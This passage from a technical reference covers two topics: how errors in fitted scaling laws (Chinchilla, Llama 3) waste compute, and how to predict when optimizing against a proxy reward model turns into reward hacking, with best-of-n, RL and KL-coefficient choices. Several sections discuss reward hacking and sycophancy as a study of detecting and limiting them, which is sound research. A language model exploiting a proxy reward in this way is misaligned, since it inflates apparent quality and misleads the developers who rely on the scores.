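instead of zero. (This approximation is this reference's own, and it closely matches the errors that Czech and colleagues report.) The budget does not appear in it, and neither do E, A or B, because they only raise or stretch the curve and don't move its turning point sideways. Every budget therefore gets the same error, and the slope of the final line is correct.

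The error grows roughly with the square of ln k, where the sweep runs from 1/k to k times the best size. With sizes from half to twice the best one, the predicted token count is 0.3% too low. With sizes from a sixteenth to 16 times the best one, ln k is four times as large, and the error grows about sixteenfold, to 5.1%. (Czech and colleagues also give the wide sweep's error as 4.1%, but that is the error in the logarithm of the line's height.) For much more unequal exponents, 0.465 and 0.155, the same two sweeps give errors of 1.7% and 23%. Real sweeps usually cover sizes within a factor of about four to eight of the center.

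Repeating the runs with new seeds wouldn't help, because nothing here is random. Testing a narrower range of sizes would reduce this error, but it would also make the fit more sensitive to noise. At half or double the best size, the loss above E is only about 2% higher than at the optimum, so a little noise could hide the curvature that the fit depends on.

### Sweeps centered in the wrong place

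In practice, nobody knows the best size before running the sweep, so the sweep's center is a guess. To isolate the effect of a bad guess, Czech and colleagues returned to equal exponents, where the error from asymmetry disappears, and centered every sweep at three times the best token count.

The method now recommended too many tokens, and the narrowest sweep had the largest error. By this reference's calculation for the same set-up, the error is about 4% for the narrowest sweep and 1.5% for the widest. The narrowest sweep runs from 1.5 to 6 times the best token count, so it does not include the optimum, and the parabola's turning point is an extrapolation. The error is only 4% because the simulated losses are exact. Noise in real runs would add to it, and Fieller's interval could easily have no limit on one side.

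Again, the slope is correct only if the offset is the same at every budget. Czech and colleagues simulated a sweep that was well centered at the smallest budget, 10¹⁷ operations, and drifted to three times the best token count at the largest, 10²¹. With the narrow range of sizes, the error grows from zero to about 4% over the sweep. The final step fits a straight line to the estimates, so it treats their errors as part of the trend. At 10²⁴ operations, the predicted token count is about 6% too high (again this reference's calculation), a larger error than at any budget in the sweep, and the error keeps growing at larger budgets. A check at the tested budgets would therefore understate the problem.

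A team can easily cause drift by accident. If it decides which sizes to try using an old rule of thumb with the wrong slope, the sweep will move steadily off center as the budget grows. Czech and colleagues see signs of this in the published curves for Chinchilla, Llama 3 and a DeepSeek model, though they don't estimate how much error it caused in each.

The two kinds of error can also combine. The predicted token count was up to 35% off with the very unequal exponents and a drifting center, even when the range of sizes was narrow. In other cases the errors partly cancelled, so an accurate prediction on one kind of data is weak evidence that the same sweep design would work on another.

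### How much compute a wrong optimum wastes

Meta used the parabola method to choose the size of its largest Llama 3 model. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the sweep covered budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² operations, and the planned run would use 3.8 × 10²⁵, or 3,800 times the largest budget tested. Extending the line to that budget gave an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, and Meta trained a model with 405 billion parameters.

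Czech and colleagues read the individual results off Meta's published graph and compared the parabola method with a fit of the whole loss surface. The parabola method's estimate of the optimal token count was about 60% higher than the surface fit's. If we apply that ratio to Meta's figure, the surface fit would give roughly 10 trillion tokens and a model of about 600 billion parameters.

That is a large error in the optimum's location, but it wastes a much smaller share of the budget. Czech and colleagues calculated the smaller budget that would have reached the same loss with the best split between model size and data, and counted the rest as waste. The waste was 6.5% of the budget, or about $1.4 million, with a 90% interval from $412,000 to $2.9 million.

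The waste is small because loss rises only with the square of the distance from the optimum. Under the Chinchilla formula, the wasted share of compute is approximately

(α + β) · u² / 2.

If the recommended token count is 60% too high, u has a magnitude of 0.47. With both exponents at 0.31, the formula gives a waste of 6.8%, close to the published 6.5%. A 10% error in the token count would waste about 0.3%. The table applies the same reasoning to the earlier examples. The waste in the first three rows was calculated for this reference, and the last row comes from Czech and colleagues.

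| Case | Error in token count | Compute wasted |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla exponents, sizes within a factor of 2 | −0.3% | under 0.001% |
| Chinchilla exponents, sizes within a factor of 16 | −5.1% | 0.08% |
| Very unequal exponents, sizes within a factor of 16 | −23% | 2.1% |
| Llama 3 results | +60% | 6.5% |

Models that handle sound or images as well as text often have more unequal exponents than text models. In simulations of two such models, with a narrow and drifting sweep, the waste was 8.0% and 10.1%.

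The dollar figure for Llama 3 is probably too low. It implies that each processor performed nearly 1,000 trillion operations per second, but Meta reports 380 to 430 trillion. At Meta's reported speeds and the same price of $2 per processor-hour, 6.5% of the budget would cost about $3.4 million. But the supposed mistake also made the model smaller and so cheaper to run. Developers of small and medium-sized models often train past the compute-optimal point for this reason. "Best" here means the lowest loss for a given training budget, and a developer who also counts the cost of running the model would choose a smaller one.

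The 60% figure is also somewhat uncertain, because it compares one extrapolation with another and nobody has trained the 600-billion-parameter alternative. Little of it comes from the shape of the curve. The two Llama 3 exponents are nearly equal, and when Czech and colleagues simulated a drifting sweep on noise-free data from the Llama 3 surface, the waste was only 0.2%, or $39,000. Most of the gap must come from other features of the real runs, such as noise, sizes bunched on one side of the optimum, and budgets where the curve was nearly flat.

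Meta's researchers expected small changes in the split to matter little at large budgets, because their curves became flatter around the minimum as the budget grew. This is right if we measure the effect in loss. But the formula for wasted compute does not include the budget, so under the Chinchilla surface a 60% error wastes about the same share of a large budget as of a small one, and that share of a large budget costs more money.

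A poor choice of model size can look harmless when measured in loss but wasteful when measured in compute. *A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models* (2025) found that the best ratio of tokens to parameters changed with the budget. Its best model sizes imply about 80 tokens per parameter at the smallest budget and about 3 at the largest. Even so, a fixed ratio of 20 stayed within 1% of the best fitted loss at every budget. A difference of 1% may not matter when comparing small models, but it would for a model like Chinchilla. On the loss surface that Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) fitted in *Chinchilla Scaling*, halving the compute at Chinchilla's scale raises the loss by about 1%.

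### Fitting the whole surface

The natural fix is to drop the parabolas and fit E, A, B, α and β to all the runs at once. If the formula is right, unequal exponents and badly centered sweeps then cause no systematic error. Hoffmann and colleagues also tried this in 2022, but their fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while their parabolas implied about 20, the ratio they used to train Chinchilla.

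Besiroglu and colleagues worked out why by reconstructing 245 runs from the positions and colors of dots in a published graph, since DeepMind never released the raw results (*Practical Scaling Laws*, 2026). The original fitting program averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, which triggered its stopping rule before it reached the best fit. When the researchers let the fit finish, it gave about 20 tokens per parameter, in agreement with the parabolas.

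The early stop also made the estimate look more precise than it was. Hoffmann and colleagues gave an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent on model size. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that an interval that narrow would have required about 600,000 runs, and Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500. Besiroglu and colleagues' own estimate of the exponent had a standard error of 0.018.

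Even rounding the exponents mattered. The 2022 paper printed β as 0.28 instead of the fitted 0.2849, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The Llama 3 paper also prints a rounded exponent for the token count, 0.53, which gives 10.5 trillion tokens at Meta's budget. An exponent of 0.537, which matches Czech and colleagues' refit, gives 15.8 trillion. The difference of 0.007 increases the answer by half because the exponent applies to such a large number.

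Czech and colleagues propose a more stable way to fit the surface. Searching over all five constants is difficult because large changes in A and B barely affect the fit near the optimum, so a program can stop while A and B are still wrong. But once the exponents α and β are fixed, the formula is linear in E, A and B, and ordinary least squares finds their best values directly. The program then only has to search over α and β.

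They ran 9,216 fits per method on noisy simulated results with very unequal exponents and a drifting sweep. The worst error in the exponent on model size was 716% for the parabolas, 44% for the standard surface fit and 34% for the new one. Even with equal exponents and perfect centering, where the parabolas have no systematic error, their estimates had about eight times the variance. These tests somewhat favor surface fitting, because the simulated losses came from the formula it fits.

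Researchers who prefer parabolas can instead filter out misleading data. One of Czech and colleagues' filters discards models that lie too far out on one side of the fitted minimum. Another discards a whole budget if its curve bends the wrong way, or if the 95% confidence interval for its curvature includes zero. This second filter is essentially the condition for a bounded Fieller interval, applied before anyone uses the turning point. On the Llama 3 results, the filters brought the parabolas and the surface fit to nearly the same recommendation. They helped less on the reconstructed Chinchilla results, where the estimated waste was 37.9% before filtering, far more than for Llama 3, and still 12.5% afterwards.

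### When the surface itself is uncertain

Surface fitting removes the errors of the parabola, but it still assumes that the Chinchilla formula holds at budgets far beyond the data. Hoffmann and colleagues saw signs that it might not when they fitted separate lines to the smallest, middle and largest thirds of their results. The slopes differed, and the trend suggested that the best models at large budgets might be smaller than predicted. *Skaling* (2026) compares the formula with a newer one that lets model size and data interact in an additional way. When both were fitted to one full grid of runs, they had similar errors far outside the fitted range. When the fit used only an L-shaped part of that grid, the Chinchilla formula's error was about six times as large.

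Even if the formula is right, the data may not determine its constants. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of runs, including those for Chinchilla and Llama 3, and looked for alternative constants that fitted each set at least as well as the standard procedure's. They then compared predictions at 300 times the largest tested budget. The predicted compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146 between the most optimistic and most pessimistic fits, depending on the set.

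Some of that range exists because the standard procedure doesn't find the best fit, but better optimization would not remove all of it. On synthetic data, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two fits within 1% of the best possible that differed by a factor of about 75. They also point out that the two-exponent search does not work directly when errors are measured on the logarithm of the loss, which is the usual method and, in their experience, extrapolates better.

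These disagreements are about how low the loss will be, and the best split between model size and data may be easier to determine. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found the original advice robust to various changes in the analysis. Still, the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues is consistent with a best ratio anywhere from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter at budgets of 10²⁶ operations or more. Under their fit, a developer who used 20 would waste about 4% of the compute if the best ratio were 40, and about 20% if it were 4.

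## Predicting when optimizing a reward model starts to do harm

The formula behind Chinchilla describes a capability, but a similar one describes a central problem in safety training. When developers optimize a language model against a proxy reward, the gold reward usually rises and then falls. Researchers call the decline overoptimization or reward hacking. If the gold reward follows a known curve, a developer could fit that curve to early measurements and calculate when to stop optimizing. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proposed the curves that later work has tested and extended.

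### Best-of-n sampling

The simplest way to optimize against a reward model is *best-of-n sampling*, which needs no training. The language model writes n answers to a prompt, and the user gets the one with the highest proxy reward. The setting is n, and a larger n means harder optimization.

To compare best-of-n with other methods, researchers convert n to a KL divergence. Suppose we rank all the answers the model might give by proxy reward, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and call the rank u. A single answer is equally likely to land at any rank. The best of n answers ranks below u only if all n of them do, which has probability uⁿ, so its rank has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of that density gives the divergence from the original model,

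KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. KL behaves roughly like a squared distance, so Gao and colleagues plot their results against its square root, d = √KL.

| n | KL (nats) | d |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 |

On this scale, even enormous increases in n are small steps. Going from 1,000 answers to 60,000 raises d by only 30%.

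### Two curves and their peaks

Measuring the gold reward with human judges would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues instead used a 6-billion-parameter reward model built by Ouyang and colleagues. This gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They dropped two smaller proxies that did barely better than chance. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy and tracked the language model's gold reward, scaled so that it averaged zero before optimization and gold scores had a standard deviation of 1.

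For best-of-n, the gold reward followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning it followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

α and β are constants fitted to the results, and β is not the KL coefficient. A larger α makes the gold reward climb faster, and a larger β makes it start falling sooner.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

d* = α/(2β), with a gold reward of α²/(4β).

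(One caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but that is the peak's location.) For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at

d* = exp(α/β − 1), with a gold reward of β·d*.

Both locations depend only on the ratio α/β, but the reinforcement-learning peak is far more sensitive to it. If the estimated ratio is 10% too high, the estimated best-of-n peak is also 10% too high in d. In the reinforcement-learning formula the ratio is in an exponent, so overestimating it by 0.5 multiplies d* by e^0.5, or about 1.65, and the KL divergence by e, or about 2.7. For example, an estimated ratio of 3 puts the best KL at 55 nats, but if the true ratio could be anywhere from 2.5 to 3.5, the best KL could be from 20 to 148 nats.

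As with model size, a large error in locating the best d can reduce the gain by much less than one might expect. If r is the chosen d divided by the best one, substituting into the two formulas shows that best-of-n keeps a share r(2 − r) of the peak gain, and reinforcement learning keeps r(1 − log r).

| Chosen d ÷ best d | Gain kept, best-of-n | Gain kept, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 60% | 74% |
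| 0.61 | 85% | 91% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.65 | 58% | 82% |
| 2 | 0% | 61% |
| 2.72 | worse than the original model | 0% |

For reinforcement learning, an error of 0.5 in α/β therefore loses 9% of the gain if the team stops too early and 18% if it stops too late. With an error of 1, stopping early keeps 74% of the gain and stopping late keeps none. A team that is unsure where the peak lies should plan to stop before its best estimate of the peak.

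The best-of-n peak is easier to locate in d than in n, because n grows exponentially with d². Suppose the true constants are α = 1 and β = 0.2, so the peak is at d = 2.5, or n ≈ 1,400. A team measures the gain at n = 4, 16 and 100, each with a standard error of 0.02, about what averaging 2,500 answers would give. Fieller's 95% interval for the peak runs from roughly n = 340 to n = 17,000 (this reference's calculation, for a typical result). But n = 100 gives 94% of the peak gain, so the team gives up little of the gain by staying inside its tested range.

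### Why the gold reward falls

Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall by themselves. Suppose the proxy reward equals the gold reward X plus independent noise Z, and both are normally distributed. Then each extra point of proxy reward brings, on average,

Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

extra points of gold reward. If the noise varies as much as the gold reward, only half of any apparent improvement is real, but the gold reward still never goes down.

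Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. In their interpretation, noise mostly lowers α, and failures on unfamiliar answers account for most of β. Larger reward models had a smaller β, which is consistent with their scoring unfamiliar answers more accurately.

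### Forecasts beyond the fitted range

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had results only up to n = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the curve fitted to the earlier results predicted the new ones well. Few fitted optima get such a fair test. However, the formula uses d, which increased by only 30% as n increased 60-fold, so this was a fairly short extrapolation.

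The evidence for the reinforcement-learning formula is weaker. Curves fitted at low KL also extrapolated well to higher KL, but the researchers had tried several formulas and rejected others partly because they extrapolated worse. The same test can't then count as independent confirmation. The formula also has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it must be wrong near the start of training. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes the slope, but it made extrapolation substantially worse. A power law, d(α − βd^γ), also has a finite slope there, and it fitted best when γ was small, which makes it almost the same as the logarithmic formula. (With γ = 1 it is the best-of-n formula.)

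DPO and related methods, known as *direct alignment*, show a similar decline. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to their results, using GPT-4's judgments of which answer was better in place of a gold reward. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL. This supports the shape of the curve, but fitting existing results better doesn't show that the formula can predict new ones.

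### What moves the peak

Gao and colleagues optimized language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy, and both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The larger model started out better and gained less. They saw similar results with a second, larger proxy, but two model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, and its gold reward also began to fall at a higher KL. A KL limit tuned for one method is therefore wrong for the other.

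A better reward model also moves the peak to a larger d. For reinforcement learning, the same α fit every proxy size, while β shrank as the proxy grew. Because β is in the exponent of the formula for d*, the change is large. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.33 to 0.25 raises d* from about 7.6 to 20.

Developers can also retrain the reward model on fresh comparisons during training. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies for this. If training covers a distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model at each stage and the same α and β throughout, the total gain is

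R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Setting the slope to zero shows that the peak moves from a distance of exp(α/β − 1) to k times that distance. The researchers did not test this prediction and expect it to fail when the stages become very short.

When the researchers added a KL penalty, the model had a higher proxy reward at any given KL than one trained without the penalty, but no higher gold reward. The penalty also made training settle at a lower KL, which they could have achieved by stopping an unpenalized run early. In this setup, choosing a KL coefficient (discussed in the next section) therefore amounted to choosing a stopping point. The paper warns that this finding may be particularly sensitive to other training settings.

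All these results measure agreement with a gold model, so they don't measure any gap between that model and what people want. They also come from language models too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. Gao and colleagues caution that their curves may not hold for models that can.

### How much optimization a dataset can support

More preference data also improves a reward model, but Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how it changes α and β. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their proxies barely beat chance. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) proposes that the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the language model's KL budget.

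The rule comes from a simplified model in which each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. Two things limit the gain.

The KL budget, K, is one limit on the gain. By a standard inequality, the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. This bound is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

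The other is the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and the data give no reason to think that any other answer is better than average. The best of m normal draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log m) on average, so a larger dataset raises the limit only slowly. Together the two arguments give

gain ≤ σ√(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

Once K passes the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons, more optimization can't help. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend increasing K in line with log(pM). Suppose a team finds that n = 100 works best with 30,000 comparisons, then expands its dataset to 300,000. Under this rule, K increases by log 10, or 2.3 nats, so n can rise to about 1,000.

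The correct multiple of log M is still unknown. Aouad and colleagues prove that some procedure keeps improving until K reaches log(p√(2M)), which grows only half as fast as the upper limit. If that slower rate is correct, the team should raise n only to about 320. The theory helps even less if a team has no earlier result to scale from. Nobody knows p for a real dataset, and even if p were known to be 1, the two bounds for 300,000 comparisons would only place the largest useful n between about 2,000 and 1.6 million.

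To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold reward each proxy reached on 128 new prompts, using best-of-n with n up to 8,192. They also tried softly reweighting the answers instead, and using labels with enough noise to change a third of them.

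Across ten combinations of proxy size, noise and method, a straight line in √log M explained between 94.7% and 99.2% of the variation in the highest gold reward. Lines in M or √M fit much worse. A line in log M fit nearly as well overall, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. Over this range √log M rises by only 40%, so ten models per combination aren't always enough to tell the two fits apart.

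These fits test the height of the peak, but the recommendation is about its location, which still rests on the theory. The experiment may not have tested large enough values of n to check it. The largest, n = 8,192, gives a K of about 8 nats. If the best K equals log M, the best n was beyond the tested range for every dataset with more than about 3,000 comparisons. The researchers also enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. Collecting more comparisons on the same prompts might help less.

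The formula also levels off where Gao and colleagues' curves peak and then fall. In the theory, an ideal proxy gives every answer its expected gold reward, given the comparisons, so optimizing it can't reduce the gold reward on average. This isn't guaranteed for real reward models. The formula can therefore suggest when further optimization stops helping, but it can't predict when the harm begins or how fast it grows.

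### Must there be only one peak?

All of these formulas assume a simple shape. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) set out to prove that it has to be simple. Their theorem covers methods, including best-of-n, that shift probability steadily toward answers with a higher proxy reward as a setting increases. It states that the expected true reward (their name for the gold reward) either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point, provided the true reward is bounded and non-negative. If that were right, a developer who found a peak would not need to check for a higher one elsewhere.

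As worded, the theorem is false. Consider a proxy that is right about the very best answers but overrates those just below them. Let the true reward be 1 when the proxy rank is between 0.5 and 0.9 or above 0.999, and 0 everywhere else. The best of n answers ranks below u with probability uⁿ, so the expected true reward is

f(n) = 0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| n | Expected true reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 |
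| 3 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.36 |
| 45 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.63 |
| 3,000 | 0.95 |

The reward peaks near n = 3, falls almost to zero near n = 45 and then rises above its first peak. A team that tested n up to 45 would find a well-bracketed optimum near n = 3 and see no sign of the better results beyond n = 900. This counterexample and the repair below are original to this reference.

The mistake in the proof is in its use of a theorem by the mathematician Samuel Karlin. Karlin's theorem takes a fixed function of rank and averages it over a family of distributions like those of best-of-n. As the setting increases, the average can't change sign more often than the function does. Khalaf and colleagues apply this to the slope of the expected reward, which is the average of

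r(u) · (1/n + log u),

where r(u) is the true reward at rank u. For any single n, this function changes sign at most once, at u = e^(−1/n). But the function itself depends on n, so Karlin's theorem doesn't apply. The sign change moves from a rank of 0.72 at n = 3 to 0.978 at n = 45 and 0.999 at n = 1,000, and different parts of the reward decide the slope each time.

The result does hold if the true reward is single-peaked, meaning that it rises with proxy rank up to some point and never rises again after it starts to fall. This follows from applying Karlin's theorem to r(u) − c, where c is any fixed level. A single-peaked reward can cross that level at most twice, first upward and then downward, so the expected reward can also cross it at most twice, in the same order. If the expected reward fell and later rose again, it would cross some level downward and then upward, which is the wrong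 order, so it can have only one peak.

Whether real rewards meet this condition has to be tested. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the average over many questions was close to a curve with one peak, but results for single questions were less regular. When they asked what is full of holes but still holds water, best-of-10 gave "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 gave an answer about tornadoes that scored −0.34, and best-of-30,000 gave one about potholes that scored 0.55. This shows that a proxy can rank a bad answer above a good one and still rank another good one above both, but a single series of samples doesn't show that the expected reward for that question has two peaks.

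Khalaf and colleagues' slides for the NeurIPS conference in 2025 still give the result as "at most one extremum", without requiring a single-peaked reward.

### Finding the best n from true-reward labels

The practical part of Khalaf and colleagues' work is HedgeTune, an algorithm that chooses n for a given model and reward model. It needs a sample of answers with both proxy and true rewards. The algorithm converts the proxy rewards to ranks and then finds the n at which the expected true reward stops changing, by solving

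∫ r(u) · (1 + n log u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0, with u from 0 to 1.

It can also tune gentler forms of selection. Soft best-of-n draws n answers and picks one at random, favoring those with a higher proxy reward by an amount the developer sets. Best-of-Poisson, which the researchers introduced, draws a random number of answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward.

Solving for a zero slope is risky if there may be more than one turning point. In the counterexample, the slope is negative at n = 10 and positive at n = 1,000, so a standard root-finding search between them would return n = 45, the worst choice in that range. It is safer to calculate the expected reward for every n of interest and choose the n with the highest value. This requires no new answers, because the same labeled sample can be reweighted for each n.

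In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the proxy wrong about the top 5%. From about n = 50, soft best-of-n with the best setting gained about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. They also trained small proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 preference pairs and used another reward model to supply the gold reward. When overoptimization occurred, tuning the setting avoided it, and when a proxy always disagreed with the gold reward, the best choice was not to optimize.

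Soft selection helped less in a test on robots. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studied models that turn images and instructions into actions. It tried four degrees of softness with 75 candidate actions, and measured how often the robot completed its task safely and how often it broke a safety constraint. No single setting was best on both measures for every kind of scoring error, so the choice again depended on which measure mattered more.

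HedgeTune's greatest difficulty is getting enough true-reward labels on the kind of answers that best-of-n selects. The second of Khalaf and colleagues' experiments used about 10 million gold scores, from 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. A reward model can supply that many, but people can't. Best-of-100 mostly selects answers from the top few percent, where few randomly chosen answers fall. By the usual formula for weighted samples, 1,000 random labels are about as informative about best-of-100 as 20 labels on answers it had selected. In the counterexample, 1,000 random labels have a 37% chance of including nothing from the top 0.1%, which would hide the second rise.

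*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem when developers use labels to correct the proxy itself. In a simplified model where the proxy overrates a few rare outputs, the number of labels needed from ordinary samples is inversely proportional to the probability of those outputs. The paper's alternative, envelope sampling, draws the answers to label from the model produced by optimizing the uncorrected proxy, with extra weight on that model's less likely outputs. The number of labels needed then no longer depends on how rare the errors were in the original model. In experiments on clinical notes and on sycophancy (the tendency to flatter or agree with users), correcting the proxy with these labels reduced reward hacking, which persisted when the labels were on the original model's answers.

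## The weight on staying close to the original model

Most developers have no gold reward they can use to detect overoptimization, so they usually rely on a KL penalty and have to choose its weight, the KL coefficient β. In the overoptimization experiments, the penalty worked much like stopping early. The best-known value comes from Ouyang and colleagues, who trained InstructGPT, the instruction-following version of GPT-3, in 2022. They put the best β at "around 0.01 and 0.02" and used 0.02 for all their models.

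### The InstructGPT sweep

Labelers rated the models' answers from 1 to 7. Ratings were poor both with no penalty and at β = 2. These results bracket the optimum only loosely, because 2 is a hundred times the value the researchers chose. In the text of the appendix, the researchers don't name the model or say how many coefficients they tried. Since they named two values a factor of two apart, the ratings were probably almost flat between them.

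They then used 0.02 for models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. They trained every size against the same 6-billion-parameter reward model and retuned the learning rate for each. Both choices make it more plausible that one coefficient would suit all three. But without knowing which sizes the sweep covered, we can't work out the regret at the others.

### One penalty did not replace another

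InstructGPT's other weight, the pretraining coefficient, applied to ordinary text and was used to restore test scores that reinforcement learning had lowered. Two of those tests, SQuADv2 and DROP, ask questions about a passage. The researchers also checked whether a stronger KL penalty alone could restore the scores.

On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, a pretraining coefficient of 20 or more restored the scores. When Ouyang and colleagues set that coefficient to zero and raised β, the weight on the penalty, as high as 2, the scores didn't recover and the reward fell considerably. The penalty had a good chance of working in these runs because it measured divergence from the original GPT-3, whose scores the researchers wanted back, rather than from the fine-tuned model that normally served as the reference.

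A likely reason is that the KL penalty applies only to the model's answers to the training prompts. A model can stay close to the reference model on those prompts and still change on reading-comprehension passages, which differ a lot from them. Pretraining text covers far more kinds of writing than the training prompts do.

The researchers set the pretraining coefficient to 27.8 for the final models and wrote that this value seemed to work well at every model size, but their SQuADv2 scores only partly support this.

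| Model | Examples in the prompt? | GPT-3 | After RL, no pretraining text | After RL, with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | yes | 58.9 | 48.1 | 58.3 |
| 6B | yes | 62.3 | 52.3 | 63.8 |
| 175B | yes | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| 1.3B | no | 52.0 | 45.4 | 45.5 |
| 6B | no | 58.7 | 47.4 | 47.2 |
| 175B | no | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |

The pretraining text repaired nearly all the damage at every model size when the prompt included a few solved examples, but without examples it didn't help the two smaller models. So whether the 27.8 setting transfers across sizes depends on whether the test prompts include examples.

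It also depends on how long training lasts. The researchers trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model for twice the usual number of episodes, with three seeds. Its scores on both tests started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below.

### Why the same coefficient gives different divergences

β sets the price of moving away from the reference model, but the distance that a model actually moves depends on much else. If training could run until no further gain was possible, the model would give each answer y the probability

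π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β),

where π₀ is the reference model and r is the reward. Only the ratio r/β appears, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

Suppose the reference model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each, and the better one has a reward 0.044 higher. At β = 0.02, the trained model gives the better answer a probability of 0.9, and the KL divergence is 0.37 nats. If another team's reward model scores the same answers on a scale twice as wide, the probability becomes 0.99 and the divergence 0.63 nats, even though both teams would report β = 0.02.

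The formula also suggests that real training with a small β rarely ends at the divergence that the penalty alone would determine. If the rewards of possible answers followed a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the final divergence would be σ²/(2β²). With σ = 1 and β = 0.02, that is 1,250 nats, and the average reward would be 50 standard deviations above the starting average. No real set of answers contains such rewards. Either the model runs out of better answers or training ends first. If training ends first, the learning rate and the number of steps help determine the divergence.

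*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* trained Pythia models, a family of open language models, to summarize Reddit posts, and in some runs reset the reference model to the current model every 200 steps. By the formula above, k such stages at a coefficient of β should produce the same model as one stage at β/k. The paper compared a coefficient of 0.3 with resets to one of 0.06 without them. At about the point where the two should have matched, the proxy rewards were similar, but the gold reward was clearly higher with resets. No fixed coefficient it tried without resets did as well. So a coefficient means little unless we also know the reference model, and even two setups with the same theoretical optimum can give different results.

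Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, trained Pythia models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters on the same summarization task. Their KL-penalized runs used β = 0.05 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ at every size. Training was stable, but the largest model stayed close to its reference model, and they conclude that the useful amount of divergence varies with model size. They rescaled rewards to a standard spread during training, so a difference in reward scale probably doesn't explain the result. But they tested only one β with one seed, so the runs can't show which β was best at any size.

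Their main experiments replaced the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, which means unpredictability. The reward became

r(x, y) − (β/|y|) · log π(y|x),

where |y| is the answer's length. This needs no reference model, but nothing pulls the model back. A KL penalty grows as the model leaves the reference, whereas the entropy bonus grows whenever the model's own answers become less likely.

The learning rate mattered more than the entropy coefficient. At 10⁻⁶, the models overoptimized at every coefficient. At 10⁻⁷, the smallest model trained stably and improved, but it did about as well with a coefficient of zero. The 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimized even at 5 × 10⁻⁸.

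Specifying the divergence itself instead of β may not avoid these problems, because the divergence a model can tolerate may vary with its size. Gao and colleagues' two sizes of language model peaked at almost the same KL, but in Çağatan and Akgün's entropy runs, the 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimized severely at divergences where the smallest and largest models did not. Gao and colleagues used one proxy for both sizes, whereas each of Çağatan and Akgün's reward models started from a fine-tuned language model, so the proxies may have differed as well. The middle size unexpectedly did worst, which could be chance because each run used a single seed.

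Transfer between model sizes failed more clearly when the sign of the entropy term was reversed, so that training penalized unpredictability. For the smallest model, a coefficient of 0.05 did about as well as the KL penalty, 0.01 constrained training too little, and 0.2 or more stalled it. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, none of the six coefficients gave a stable improvement, even at lower learning rates, so 0.05 would have failed there even though it was a reasonable choice based on the smallest model. The pattern also reversed in the larger model, where small coefficients stalled training and large ones led to overoptimization.

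### Later values of β

Later experiments used larger coefficients than InstructGPT did.

| Work | Training | β tried | β used |
|---|---|---|---|
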